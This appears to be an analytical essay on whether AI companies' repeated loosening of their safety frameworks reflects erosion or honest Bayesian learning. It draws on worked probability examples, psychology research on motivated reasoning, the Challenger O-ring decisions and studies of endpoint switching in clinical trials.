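A worked example shows how honest learning can produce a run of loosenings. A company has released an AI system and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous. A dangerous system has a 30 per cent chance of causing an incident each year, and a safe one never causes any. Each year, the company checks for incidents, updates its estimate of the danger, and adjusts its rules to match.

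The chance of an incident in the first year is 20 per cent of 30 per cent, or 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent consists of 80 points in which the system is safe and 14 in which it is dangerous but nothing has happened yet. After a year without an incident, the company should therefore put the probability that the system is dangerous at 14 divided by 94, or 14.9 per cent, and after an incident it should raise it to 100 per cent. The weighted average is 0.94 × 14.9 + 0.06 × 100, or 20 per cent, as the theorem requires.

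After n quiet years, the belief is 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ divided by (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ).

| Quiet years in a row | Belief that the system is dangerous | Chance of a quiet run this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | – |
| 1 | 14.9% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 83.4% |

This company makes no mistakes, yet it has an 83 per cent chance of loosening its rules five times in five years. An observer who expected honest revisions to go both ways would then wrongly accuse it of erosion. In the other 17 per cent of cases there is an incident, and the company's belief has to jump from 15 per cent or less (20 per cent if the incident comes in the first year) to certainty.

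In the example, the loosenings get smaller over time, because the belief falls by 5.1 points in the first year and only 1.6 in the fifth. If a real company's loosenings grow while its evidence stays the same, quiet years do not explain them.

The company also has to tighten its rules after an incident. If it would have found a reason not to, it was never entitled to relax them after the quiet years, because the two revisions balance only if it is prepared to make both.

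Finally, the quiet years are informative only because a dangerous system would probably have caused trouble. If it caused a visible incident in just 1 per cent of years, five quiet years would lower the belief that the system is dangerous only from 20 per cent to 19.2. A company that loosens its rules because nothing has gone wrong is therefore assuming it would have noticed if something had. That is a strong assumption for risks such as help with biological weapons, where a dangerous model might do no visible harm for years and then contribute to a catastrophe.

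Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the same pattern with a politician who loses an election if he makes a single gaffe. Suppose there are 100 days left and his chance of a gaffe is about 0.7 per cent a day. Half the time he will make no gaffe and win, and an observer's belief in his victory will have risen 100 times without once falling. Augenblick and Rabin therefore conclude that nobody can show a person to be irrational from a single series of very small changes in belief, however regular.

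They also say that other tests would be better than theirs at detecting drift towards a particular conclusion, such as one a person is motivated to reach. The obvious test requires the researcher to know which conclusion that is. For AI companies this is usually easy to guess, because a looser rule is usually cheaper. It is harder to find enough series of revisions to test.

The theorem is about whether changes of belief can be predicted on average, and counting their directions doesn't measure that. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reason rationally by having them work through forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of scientific papers. A separate model estimated how strongly each model leaned towards an answer before and after its reasoning. Models tended to end up leaning further towards the answer they had favoured at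 the start, so their changes of belief were predictable from where they began. On questions with known answers, models with a stronger tendency to do this were also less accurate.

He and colleagues measured this by the size of each change. They rejected an alternative measure that used only the direction of each change, partly because the results looked random. The same objection applies to counting loosenings.

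### A rule is not a belief

A company's rules depend partly on its beliefs about danger, but also on how careful it wants to be and what it gives up by being careful. The argument so far leaves out the last two, and a change in either can move the rules in one direction even if the company's reasoning is sound.

Tarn might make its first draft deliberately strict. Its staff think a model becomes dangerous when it scores about 80 per cent on the virus test, but they could easily be off by 10 points. Releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one, so they set the threshold two margins of error below their best guess, at 60. A year later, better studies put the danger point at 78, give or take 5, and Tarn moves the threshold to 68. After another year, the estimate is 77, give or take 2, and Tarn moves the threshold to 73.

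Tarn has now loosened its rule twice, although both rounds of evidence showed that models become dangerous at a *lower* score than its staff had thought. Its best guess of the dangerous score can move either way, as the theorem requires. But new evidence tends to reduce uncertainty, which shrinks the safety margin, so the threshold tends to rise.

Engineers use cautious starting points like this on purpose. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common way to estimate how often a safety system fails. Engineers add one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, then divide the first total by the second. Before any trials, the estimate is 1 in 2. After 98 trials without a failure, it has fallen 98 times in a row, to 1 in 100. If nobody believed that the system would fail half the time, everyone could have predicted this. The predictable fall doesn't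 violate the martingale property, because that property applies to a person's honest best guess and the engineers' first figure was a precaution.

The strict-start explanation can excuse a lot, so it needs limits. The loosenings should come with studies that narrowed the uncertainty, and they should stop when there is no margin left to remove. In the example, Tarn could not justify going above 77 on its current evidence. The explanation is also more credible if the company says at the outset that it is being strict on purpose, because almost any company can claim this later. Magic came close to this when it announced in advance that its threshold might rise.

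A change in costs can also change a rule. Suppose Tarn holds back a model when the probability that it is dangerous, times the damage it would do, exceeds the cost of waiting. If the damage is 100 units and waiting costs 5, Tarn holds back any model with more than a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Then a rival releases a similar model, customers start to leave, and the cost of waiting rises to 15, so Tarn holds back only models with more than a 15 per cent chance. Last year Tarn would have held back a model with a 10 per cent chance, and this year it releases one, though nobody there has changed their mind about the danger.

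The martingale property does not apply to this kind of strategic adaptation, because costs need not rise and fall equally often. They might rise for years in a market where competition keeps increasing.

Rules also lack a natural scale. A probability has to lie between 0 and 100 per cent, which lets Augenblick and Rabin work out how much movement in a person's estimates would be too much. They show that this is impossible for estimates of a quantity with no such limits, unless one also knows how uncertain the person was. Estimates that jump back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange if the true value had to be 0 or 1, but quite ordinary if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Scores on a company's own test present the same problem, and phrases such as "adequate safeguards" are even harder to judge. An outsider can see that a rule has moved, but often can't tell whether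 it moved further than the evidence warranted.

So far the argument mostly favours the companies, but the growing ability of AI models counts against them. The quiet-years example concerned a single system that stayed the same, and Yudkowsky states his rule specifically for a "fixed proposition". AI companies replace their models every few months, so five quiet years with older models are weaker evidence about a new one that can do things the older ones could not.

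In the example, the first quiet year lowers the company's estimate that its system is dangerous from 20 to 14.9 per cent. Suppose the company then releases a more capable version, which may be dangerous even if the old one was safe. If the chance of that is 6 per cent when the old version was safe, the estimate returns to 20 per cent, cancelling the effect of the quiet year. If the chance is 10 per cent, the estimate rises to 23.4 per cent, and the company should become more careful even though nothing went wrong that year.

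An honest framework doesn't always have to get stricter on paper. In an if-then commitment, a more capable model triggers stronger safeguards, so the company can become more careful without changing the text. But that works only if the company leaves the trigger in place. Raising a threshold shortly before a model would cross it removes the protection just as rising capability makes it necessary, and needs better evidence than raising a threshold that no model is close to.

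### How much five loosenings are worth

Suppose that a company whose rules are eroding loosens them in 90 per cent of its revisions, while a company that is learning does so in 50 per cent. If the revisions are independent, the chance of five loosenings in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, under erosion and 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, under learning. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 19 to 1 in favour of erosion.

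If the learning company began with a strict draft and loosens 75 per cent of the time, its chance of five loosenings is 24 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1. If it is instead the company from the quiet-years example, its chance is 83 per cent, and five loosenings are slightly more likely from it than from the eroding company. The last column shows the probability that someone should give to erosion after the five loosenings if she began by thinking erosion and learning equally likely.

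| How the honest company revises | Chance of five loosenings | Likelihood ratio (erosion : learning) | Belief in erosion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosens 50% of the time | 3% | 19 : 1 | 95% |
| Strict start, loosens 75% of the time | 24% | 2.5 : 1 | 71% |
| Five quiet years | 83% | 0.7 : 1 | 41% |

The company's behaviour is the same in every row, so the verdict moves from near-certain erosion to probable innocence only because the observer's assumption about honest companies changes. These percentages are invented, and no one has measured how often an AI company known to be learning honestly would loosen its rules. Zhu writes that "no theory predicts symmetric revision" and reports the share of loosenings without treating 50 per cent as the honest figure, which seems right. Someone who thinks the record is damning because it is so far from an even split needs an argument for expecting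 one.

Strategic adaptation makes the direction of revisions even less informative. If pressure from rivals also leads companies to loosen 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio between erosion and strategic adaptation is one, and a run of loosened commitments, however long, doesn't help distinguish them.

A tightening changes the odds more than a loosening does in this kind of calculation. With a strict start, each loosening multiplies the odds of erosion by 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, while each tightening multiplies them by 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. One tightening therefore cancels about five loosenings. For Tarn's imagined record of nine loosenings and one tightening, the ratio in favor of erosion is about 40 to 1 if honest companies loosen half the time, but only 2 to 1 if they start strict. So it is worth finding out whether a company tightened its rules when it received bad news, even if it did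 so only once.

A critic who counts loosenings as evidence of erosion also has to count tightenings as evidence against it. Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite habit with the witch trials, which Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, attacked in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft. They also took a virtuous life as proof, since witches pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who dismisses every tightening as public relations reasons similarly. Some tightenings are cosmetic, but a critic who says so should expect fewer or weaker ones from an honest company, and should be able to say how to tell them from real ones.

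### Hundreds of changes, a dozen revisions

The calculation above multiplies the probabilities of separate revisions together, which is valid only if the revisions are independent. The 306 individual changes in Zhu's study, 75 per cent of which were loosenings, may not be independent. If they were, they would favour a process that loosens three times in four over one that loosens half the time by about 400,000 trillion to one.

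No set of policy documents could justify that much confidence. Suppose a company decides to drop its promise to pause on its own. Its staff then have to edit the clause about pausing, the clauses about the tests that would have led to a pause, the clause about who can order one, and perhaps a dozen others. These edits all go in the same direction because they carry out one decision. They are strong evidence that the decision loosened the policy, but they are not a dozen separate pieces of evidence about why the company made it.

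Nine of the twelve revisions in the study contained more loosenings than tightenings. If each revision is counted once, the odds fall to less than 5 to 1 in favour of a process that loosens three times in four. That figure is probably too low, because this method treats a revision with 56 loosenings and 4 tightenings the same as one with a narrow majority. Still, the true figure is much closer to 5 to 1 than to 400,000 trillion to 1.

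Zhu's margin of error for the 75 per cent figure, 70 to 80 per cent, assumes that every change is independent. But the share of loosenings varies so much between revisions that a range of roughly 62 to 87 per cent is more realistic. This wider range implies that the 306 changes contain about as much information as 60 independent ones. It is still above 50 per cent, so the tilt towards loosening is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although twelve revisions are too few to estimate the range precisely.

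The revisions are not fully independent of one another either. Anthropic and xAI account for six of the twelve, and a company's second loosening may just complete a decision it made at the time of the first. Companies also react to the same events and read each other's frameworks. Six of the revisions came out between February and July 2026, soon after California's law took effect, and if that law led several companies to soften their wording, their revisions share a cause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added provisions about competitors' models in 2025, and the earlier provision may have influenced the later one.

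Selective attention can distort the count of loosenings and tightenings. Suppose a company makes 100 changes, 50 in each direction. Journalists and campaigners notice 90 per cent of the loosenings, because a broken promise makes a good story, but only 30 per cent of the tightenings. Their list has 45 loosenings and 15 tightenings, so three-quarters of the changes on it are loosenings, even though the company made equal numbers of each.

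A reader who knows about this can correct for it by working out what share of an honest company's listed changes would be loosenings. Here that share is 75 per cent instead of 50. For an eroding company that loosens 90 per cent of the time, it is 96 per cent. Five loosenings from such a list therefore favour erosion by about 3.5 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

Zhu's figure avoids this problem because the study records changes in both directions. Lists compiled from news stories or memory usually have it. The companies' own change logs tend to be biased the other way, since they list a larger share of the tightenings than of the loosenings.

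## How can people loosen a standard and believe they are correcting it?

Nearly every standard has real faults, and people look hardest for them when the standard gets in their way. Because the faults they find are real, they can loosen the standard and sincerely believe they are correcting it. Psychologists have tested several versions of this idea, with mixed results. The clearest example in an organisation is probably the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers and managers came to accept more and more damage while largely following their own procedures.

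### Wanting a conclusion, within limits

Kunda thinks people can reach a conclusion they want only if they can build a plausible case for it. To build that case, they search their memories for supporting facts and rules, and they don't notice that they would have come up with different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

In a 1989 experiment by Klein and Kunda, participants who expected to play a history quiz saw a man get a perfect score on some sample questions. Some expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. Expected opponents rated his ability lower than expected partners did. They also thought the average student would do better on the questions and that luck mattered more, so they had changed their minds about the test as well as the man. But they still rated him above average, since a perfect score was hard to ignore.

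The researchers assigned the roles at random, so different beliefs about quizzes can't easily explain the result. Many of the studies Kunda reviews lack this protection. In one of her own, from 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot didn't doubt the article, as they should have if heavy consumers simply had better reasons to think caffeine was harmless. The difference among the women also disappeared when the article described the risk as less serious.

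Sherman and Kunda followed this up by giving people a detailed description of a caffeine study. Readers whose habits the study threatened listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated those methods as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones, so they must have read the description with some care. A technically competent critique of a safety test can be biased in the same way.

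The shifts are often modest. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people who had agreed to describe a dull task as fun and exciting later rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with the usual rating of about −0.45. Their opinions had moved towards what they had said but were still far from it.

Vague standards seem to make this easier. Dunning and colleagues found that people were more likely to consider themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones, and that the tendency shrank when the researchers supplied specific definitions. If safety rules work the same way, Tarn's staff could more easily convince themselves that their safeguards were "adequate" than that testers had spent 300 hours failing to get past them.

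High stakes may not help either. Kunda suspected that people who would suffer serious consequences for being wrong might work harder to justify what they wanted to believe, though in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

### Checking until the answer improves

Biased reasoning can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. Ditto and Lopez (1992) told participants that they were testing themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people who were hoping for green waited much longer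 before they accepted the answer.

In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, most of which were unflattering. They could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, apparently looking for something good to say.

Repeating only the tests that give unwelcome results can bias the outcome, even if staff run every test properly and have a sensible reason for each repeat. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a noisy safety test by luck. If Tarn accepts a pass at once but repeats the test up to twice after a failure, the model's chance of getting through rises to 66 per cent. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one.

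However, people may have an innocent reason to examine an unwelcome result more closely: it surprises them, and surprising results are more likely to be mistakes. Lord, Ross and Lepper found in 1979 that supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with whichever study contradicted their views, but they might have done so because that study seemed implausible to them.

Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross tried to separate the two explanations in 2011 by finding people whose hopes and beliefs conflicted. Their participants believed that home care was better for children than day care, but planned to use day care themselves. They favoured whichever research method appeared to show that day care was just as good, so their wishes seemed to influence their judgments more than their beliefs did. Charles Ebersole later repeated the experiment with a much larger sample that included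 existing parents, and found that people's beliefs, not their wishes, predicted how they judged the studies.

The failed replication makes it much harder to attribute a company's behaviour to motivated reasoning. Tarn's staff closely checked the virus test after their model scored 70 per cent, but they might have done the same if they had merely expected a lower score. It would help to know what they do when a model scores much lower than they expect. If they are only reacting to surprise, we would expect them to check that result just as closely.

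Bias of some kind is well established in politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined many experiments on whether people judge information more favourably when it suits their side. The average correlation was 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The effect is modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and the experiments don't show whether wishes or prior beliefs cause it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to tell motivated reasoning apart from other processes as one of three basic open questions.

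### Choosing the criteria after meeting the candidate

Tarn could also leave the test alone and change its mind about what matters. In a 2005 study, Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated, and the researchers varied whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Participants decided that the job called for whatever the man had, so they considered education more important when he was educated. They did not think that the men were more streetwise or better educated than women with the same description.

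When participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared, which suggests that the shifting criteria were part of the cause. Fixing a capability threshold before testing a model, rather than afterwards, is a similar commitment.

But this experiment has not held up well. In a larger replication about fifteen years later, male participants favoured the women, and the applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did adjust the criteria, but in favour of women. The theory could still be right if the preferred group had changed and people still bent the criteria towards it, but the researchers also found signs that participants who were familiar with such experiments were trying not to look sexist.

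The evidence for committing to criteria in advance is better. Ebersole asked some participants which research method they trusted more before telling them what the day-care studies had found, and this removed the bias towards their prior beliefs. So setting the standard early may help even if wishful thinking has little to do with the problem.

### Do people learn more from good news?

Economists have tested a more precise version of the theory, in which people adjust their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In 2011, Eil and Rao ranked participants in groups of ten by intelligence or by how attractive others found them. Participants repeatedly estimated their own rank, each time then learning whether they ranked above or below another randomly chosen member of the group. They revised their estimates roughly as probability theory requires after good news, but after bad news their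 revisions were more erratic and depended less on how informative the news was.

Möbius and colleagues asked students how likely it was that they had scored in the top half on an intelligence quiz. The students then received several hints about whether they had, each with a 75 per cent chance of being correct. They revised their estimates too little after both good and bad hints, but especially after bad ones. The bias was much weaker in a control experiment that had nothing to do with their own ability.

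Even a moderate bias like this could produce a series of changes in one direction. A hint that is right three times in four should multiply the odds by 3 if it is good news and divide them by 3 if it is bad. Imagine someone who multiplies by 3 after good news but divides by only 1.73 after bad news. If she starts at 50 per cent confidence and gets one hint of each kind, the two should cancel out, but she ends up at 63 per cent. After five of each, she is at 94 per cent, when she should still be at 50.

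Other economists have failed to find the effect, or have found it where motivation could not explain it. Coutts (2019) compared questions about people's own performance, questions on which they could gain or lose money, and questions in which they had no stake. Good and bad news had unequal effects, but the same pattern appeared in all three groups, including the questions in which people had no stake. Coutts therefore warned against treating unequal updating as a sign of motivation. Barron (2021) tested purely financial news and found no asymmetry. On average, participants came close to the correct answer, and no sizeable group consistently favoured good news.

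Perhaps these results differ because self-image biases people more than money does, though that doesn't explain why Coutts found no special effect for people's own performance. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a similar dispute among psychologists. Kunda thought any wish about the outcome, including a wish for money, could bias reasoning, while others argue that an interest has this effect only if it involves how people see themselves. If those others are right, the revenue from a new model may distort a safety team's judgement less than the team's belief that its company is the careful one.

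### The O-rings

The psychological experiments mostly concern one person making one judgement. At NASA, many people made a series of judgements over more than four years, and a presidential commission later examined those judgements in detail.

Two solid-fuel boosters, made by Morton Thiokol, helped lift each shuttle. The company built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage either ring.

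In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded about 0.05 inches of a primary ring that was roughly a quarter of an inch thick. The engineers had not expected any erosion. They blamed the putty that shielded the joint, made changes and kept flying. A year later, the agency concluded that the backup ring might not seal if the joint flexed under pressure, so a failure of the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA issued a waiver that allowed flights to continue.

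Erosion returned in early 1984. This time the engineers calculated how deep it could get and pointed to tests in which rings with deeper damage had still held. They now considered erosion acceptable if it stayed within a limit.

In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch yet, engineers found that gas had got past a primary O-ring in a booster joint and left soot in front of the backup ring. NASA accepted this at the next review, partly because the joint had a backup, even though it had decided in 1982 that it could not rely on one. That April, gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup as well. NASA then formally restricted further launches, but the manager of the booster programme waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

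The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying at temperatures below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the January 1985 launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Challenger launched at about 36°F (2°C). A booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

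The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that the criteria in NASA's flight reviews often showed a "gradually decreasing strictness". When a shuttle survived a risk, reviewers tended to treat that as a reason to accept the risk again. They even said the erosion left a safety factor of three, because it had gone only a third as deep as the damage needed to make a ring fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing.

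A rational person does become less worried after enough uneventful years, but these flights came back with evidence that the joint did not work as its designers had intended. The safe landings were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. According to Feynman, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the shuttle had a 79 per cent chance of surviving its first 24 flights. If the managers were right, the chance was almost 100 per cent, so 24 successes favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.

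Feynman found a similar drift in the main engines. American aviation regulators treated a cracked turbine blade as a failure, whereas NASA came to count only blades that had fractured. But he found that the group responsible for the shuttle's flight software had kept its standards, even though it belonged to the same agency and faced the same budget and schedule pressures. It had a separate team of testers who examined the software as a sceptical customer would and treated any error they found late in the process as very serious.

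### Normal procedure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and interviews for her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. She also concluded that many actions that looked like misconduct to outsiders, such as issuing waivers, were routine at NASA.

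Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers would find a sign of danger, formally acknowledge it, analyse it, judge the risk acceptable and approve the next flight. That decision then became the starting point when they found something worse. Each step was small and came with an engineering argument, so the engineers never had to approve the whole change from "no erosion" to "gas may burn through a ring" in a single meeting.

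Vaughan claims that nobody *needed* to act in bad faith. This does not imply that everybody was blameless or that nobody saw the danger. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in July 1985 that a joint failure could kill people. Vaughan also considers production pressure important. In her account, it had shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal, so they did not experience it as a temptation to cut corners. By the definitions used here, the O-ring standard eroded, even if everyone involved thought they were learning about O-rings.

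The commission was harder on the managers, concluding that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Several engineers testified that NASA usually asked them to show that a launch was safe, but that this time they had to show it was unsafe. These two demands look a lot like Gilovich's two questions. Vaughan replies that NASA routinely demanded hard numbers from its engineers, and that their case about temperature was weak by that standard. Both accounts can be partly right, because a demand for rigour that everyone regards as normal still does harm if it is applied mostly to bad news.

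The comparison with AI is limited because NASA's engineers could take a booster apart and measure the damage, while an AI company often can't tell how close its model came to causing harm. This makes it harder to show that a company is ignoring warnings, but the company also has less evidence to justify relaxing a rule.

### Why loosenings go unreported

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialisation hides the overall picture. If structural secrecy explains the gaps in companies' change logs, the gaps should be irregular and should not tend to make the company look better.

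The sociologists Meyer and Rowan offered a different theory in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt formal rules partly to look legitimate and then keep those rules separate from their daily work, a practice called decoupling. Nils Brunsson later described how organisations can satisfy conflicting demands by saying one thing and doing another. Decoupling would lead companies to say less about loosenings than about other changes.

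Zhu finds some support for both. The many vague entries in the change logs suggest structural secrecy. Companies that listed more separate items also tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, although this comparison covers only eight revisions.

Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of loosenings, compared with 52 per cent of tightenings, which fits decoupling better. They also did not mention 23 of their 31 outright removals of commitments, or six of the eight commitments they moved to other documents. Anthropic's first revision showed the opposite pattern, but it contained only ten tightenings.

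New commitments fit decoupling less well. A company concerned with appearances should want to advertise them, yet companies failed to identify 62 per cent of them, a higher share than for tightenings. Meta's rewrite added 57, and its writers may have had too many to list, which again looks like structural secrecy. Decoupling and structural secrecy could easily operate together.

Decoupling in its original sense is also hard to test with these documents. Meyer and Rowan wrote about the gap between an organisation's formal rules and its actual work, while Zhu compares two public texts, a framework and the company's description of how it changed. A company that wanted to hide a loosening would take a risk by publishing the new wording, although few readers compare the versions line by line.

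Neither theory establishes a motive, since enthusiasm for the new measures could produce the same silence. Silence is also poor evidence of why a company changed the rule. A company might loosen a threshold because of excellent evidence and forget to list the change, or loosen it to keep up with a rival and announce the change in the opening paragraph.

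## How do drug trials tell a justified change of endpoint from a self-serving one?

Medical researchers mainly ask whether the people who changed an endpoint had already seen the results and whether they told readers about the change. Outsiders can sometimes check both, but they can rarely check the motive for the change.

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, pain and days in hospital. The primary endpoint is the one researchers choose as the main test of whether the treatment works. They write it into the trial's protocol, and since 2005 leading medical journals have required them to register the trial publicly before enrolling any patients. Critics call it endpoint switching when researchers publish a different primary endpoint from the one they planned.

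### Why the endpoint has to come first

Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers compare treated and untreated patients on ten independent endpoints. By the usual convention, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Each endpoint therefore has a 95 per cent chance of showing no significant difference. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result.

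Some of those results would make the drug look harmful. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counts only errors in the drug's favour. Each endpoint has a 2.5 per cent chance of such an error, so a trial with ten endpoints has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one. That is about nine times the risk with a single endpoint fixed in advance. The increase is smaller if the endpoints tend to rise and fall together, as deaths and heart attacks do.

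A single vague endpoint can give researchers the same freedom. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, gives the example of a 24-week trial whose protocol names only "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells. That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. Researchers who try all four and report the best one have switched endpoints, even though the protocol is unchanged.

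However, a strict rule that excludes chance findings will sometimes exclude real ones too. The Physicians' Health Study tested aspirin with deaths from all causes as its primary endpoint. Partway through, the data suggested that aspirin was unlikely to reduce deaths overall but did prevent heart attacks, and the committee monitoring the data recommended stopping. The FDA did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks on this evidence, because heart attacks were not the primary endpoint.

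### What researchers change, and in which direction

In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the published articles from 102 trials with the protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They could identify a primary outcome in 82 trials. Of these, 51 (62 per cent) had a major discrepancy that the articles did not mention, usually because the researchers had dropped, demoted, added or promoted a primary outcome.

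The changes did not lean clearly in one direction. In 16 trials they favoured statistically significant results, in 14 they favoured non-significant ones, in 11 they did some of each, and in 10 the direction was unclear. Yet the odds that the same researchers reported a result in full were higher if it was significant, 2.4 times as high for measures of benefit and 4.7 times as high for measures of harm.

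An even split is weak evidence of honesty. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may have wanted to drop a significant result if it favoured the other treatment, or may have hoped to find no difference in side effects.

Asking the researchers did not help much. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire, 42 denied leaving any outcomes out of their articles, although the documents showed that all 42 had done so. Chan and colleagues could not tell how many had forgotten, misunderstood or lied.

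Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, used public registries instead of confidential protocols. They looked at 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from high-impact journals. Only 147 had been registered before the trial ended with a clearly specified primary outcome. In 46 of those (31 per cent), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them (83 per cent) it favoured a significant result.

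If each change were equally likely to favour a significant result or not, 19 or more out of 23 would favour one about once in 770 times. But this is weak evidence about any single trial. If self-serving changes always favour a significant result and honest ones do so half the time, the figures imply 15 self-serving changes and 8 honest ones. Four of the honest changes would also have favoured a significant result, so their direction would not distinguish them from the 15 self-serving ones.

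Later comparisons are less one-sided. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found that 32 of 56 discrepancies (57 per cent) in gastroenterology and liver disease trials favoured a significant result. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (2022) puts the figure at 6 of 16. Both samples are small, and the colorectal researchers, like Mathieu and colleagues, could not judge every case.

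A larger study, *Incidence of Primary End Point Changes* (Florez, Abi Jaoude and colleagues, 2023), found that 145 of 755 late-stage cancer trials (19 per cent) had changed a primary endpoint after they began. Of the trials that changed an endpoint, 61 per cent succeeded, compared with 51 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for funding and for whether the trial had recruited enough patients.

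If the two groups were otherwise alike, the changes would account for about 15 extra successes among the 145 trials, and nobody could say which 15. But the groups may not be alike. Florez and colleagues suggest that trials whose researchers change endpoints for good reasons, before seeing the results, may be more likely to succeed anyway.

### Changes that leave no trace in the latest version

Researchers can update a registry entry at any time, so an article may match the current entry even though the endpoint has changed. For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues therefore read the full registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 23 per cent of trials, researchers changed a primary outcome after the trial had started. Many changes were to details such as when a measurement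 was taken, but in 8 per cent of trials researchers added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome.

For a random sample of 292 trials, Holst and colleagues also checked the published articles. More than half of the trials (161) had changed a primary outcome, in the registry or on publication. In 41 of these, the latest registry entry agreed with the article, so a reader who checked only that entry would have missed the change. Only two of the 161 articles disclosed a change.

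Drug trials changed endpoints unusually often during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) found that 71 per cent of 122 trials changed a primary outcome between their first and last registry entries, but only 7 per cent did so between the last entry and the article. Many of these changes may have been sensible, since doctors were still learning how to measure recovery from a new disease. Researchers also seem to have been more open about them. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023) found that 19 of 87 registry entries had changed, and that the publications justified 8 of those changes.

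The most recent study, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026), compared the first and latest registry entries of 54 trials and found important changes to primary outcomes in 26. Counting smaller changes too, 51 trials had changed something of substance. For 50 of those, the changes mostly entered the registry after the researchers had finished collecting their main data, and often after they had published. About 90 per cent of the 51 trials disclosed none of their changes.

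Some late changes are probably just paperwork, even though they look bad. A registry date shows when somebody updated the entry, which may be long after the decision, and the most common kind of change made an outcome more precise. Florez and colleagues say the same may be true of their cancer trials, where more than half of the changes visible in the registry came after the main data were complete.

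Commercial interest does not reliably predict changes either. Holst and colleagues found registry changes in 47 per cent of industry-sponsored trials and 14 per cent of others, though they suggest that companies may keep their entries more up to date. But Forbes and colleagues found important changes to a primary outcome less often in industry-funded trials than in others.

Open records can also make honest researchers look worse. Florez and colleagues detected endpoint changes in 32 per cent of trials with several published versions of their protocol or a published summary of changes, but in only 16 per cent of trials with one published version or none. Some of that difference probably arises because changes are easier to detect when the records are public. An AI company that leaves its old frameworks online could likewise look worse than one that overwrites them.

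### How journals and researchers answered their critics

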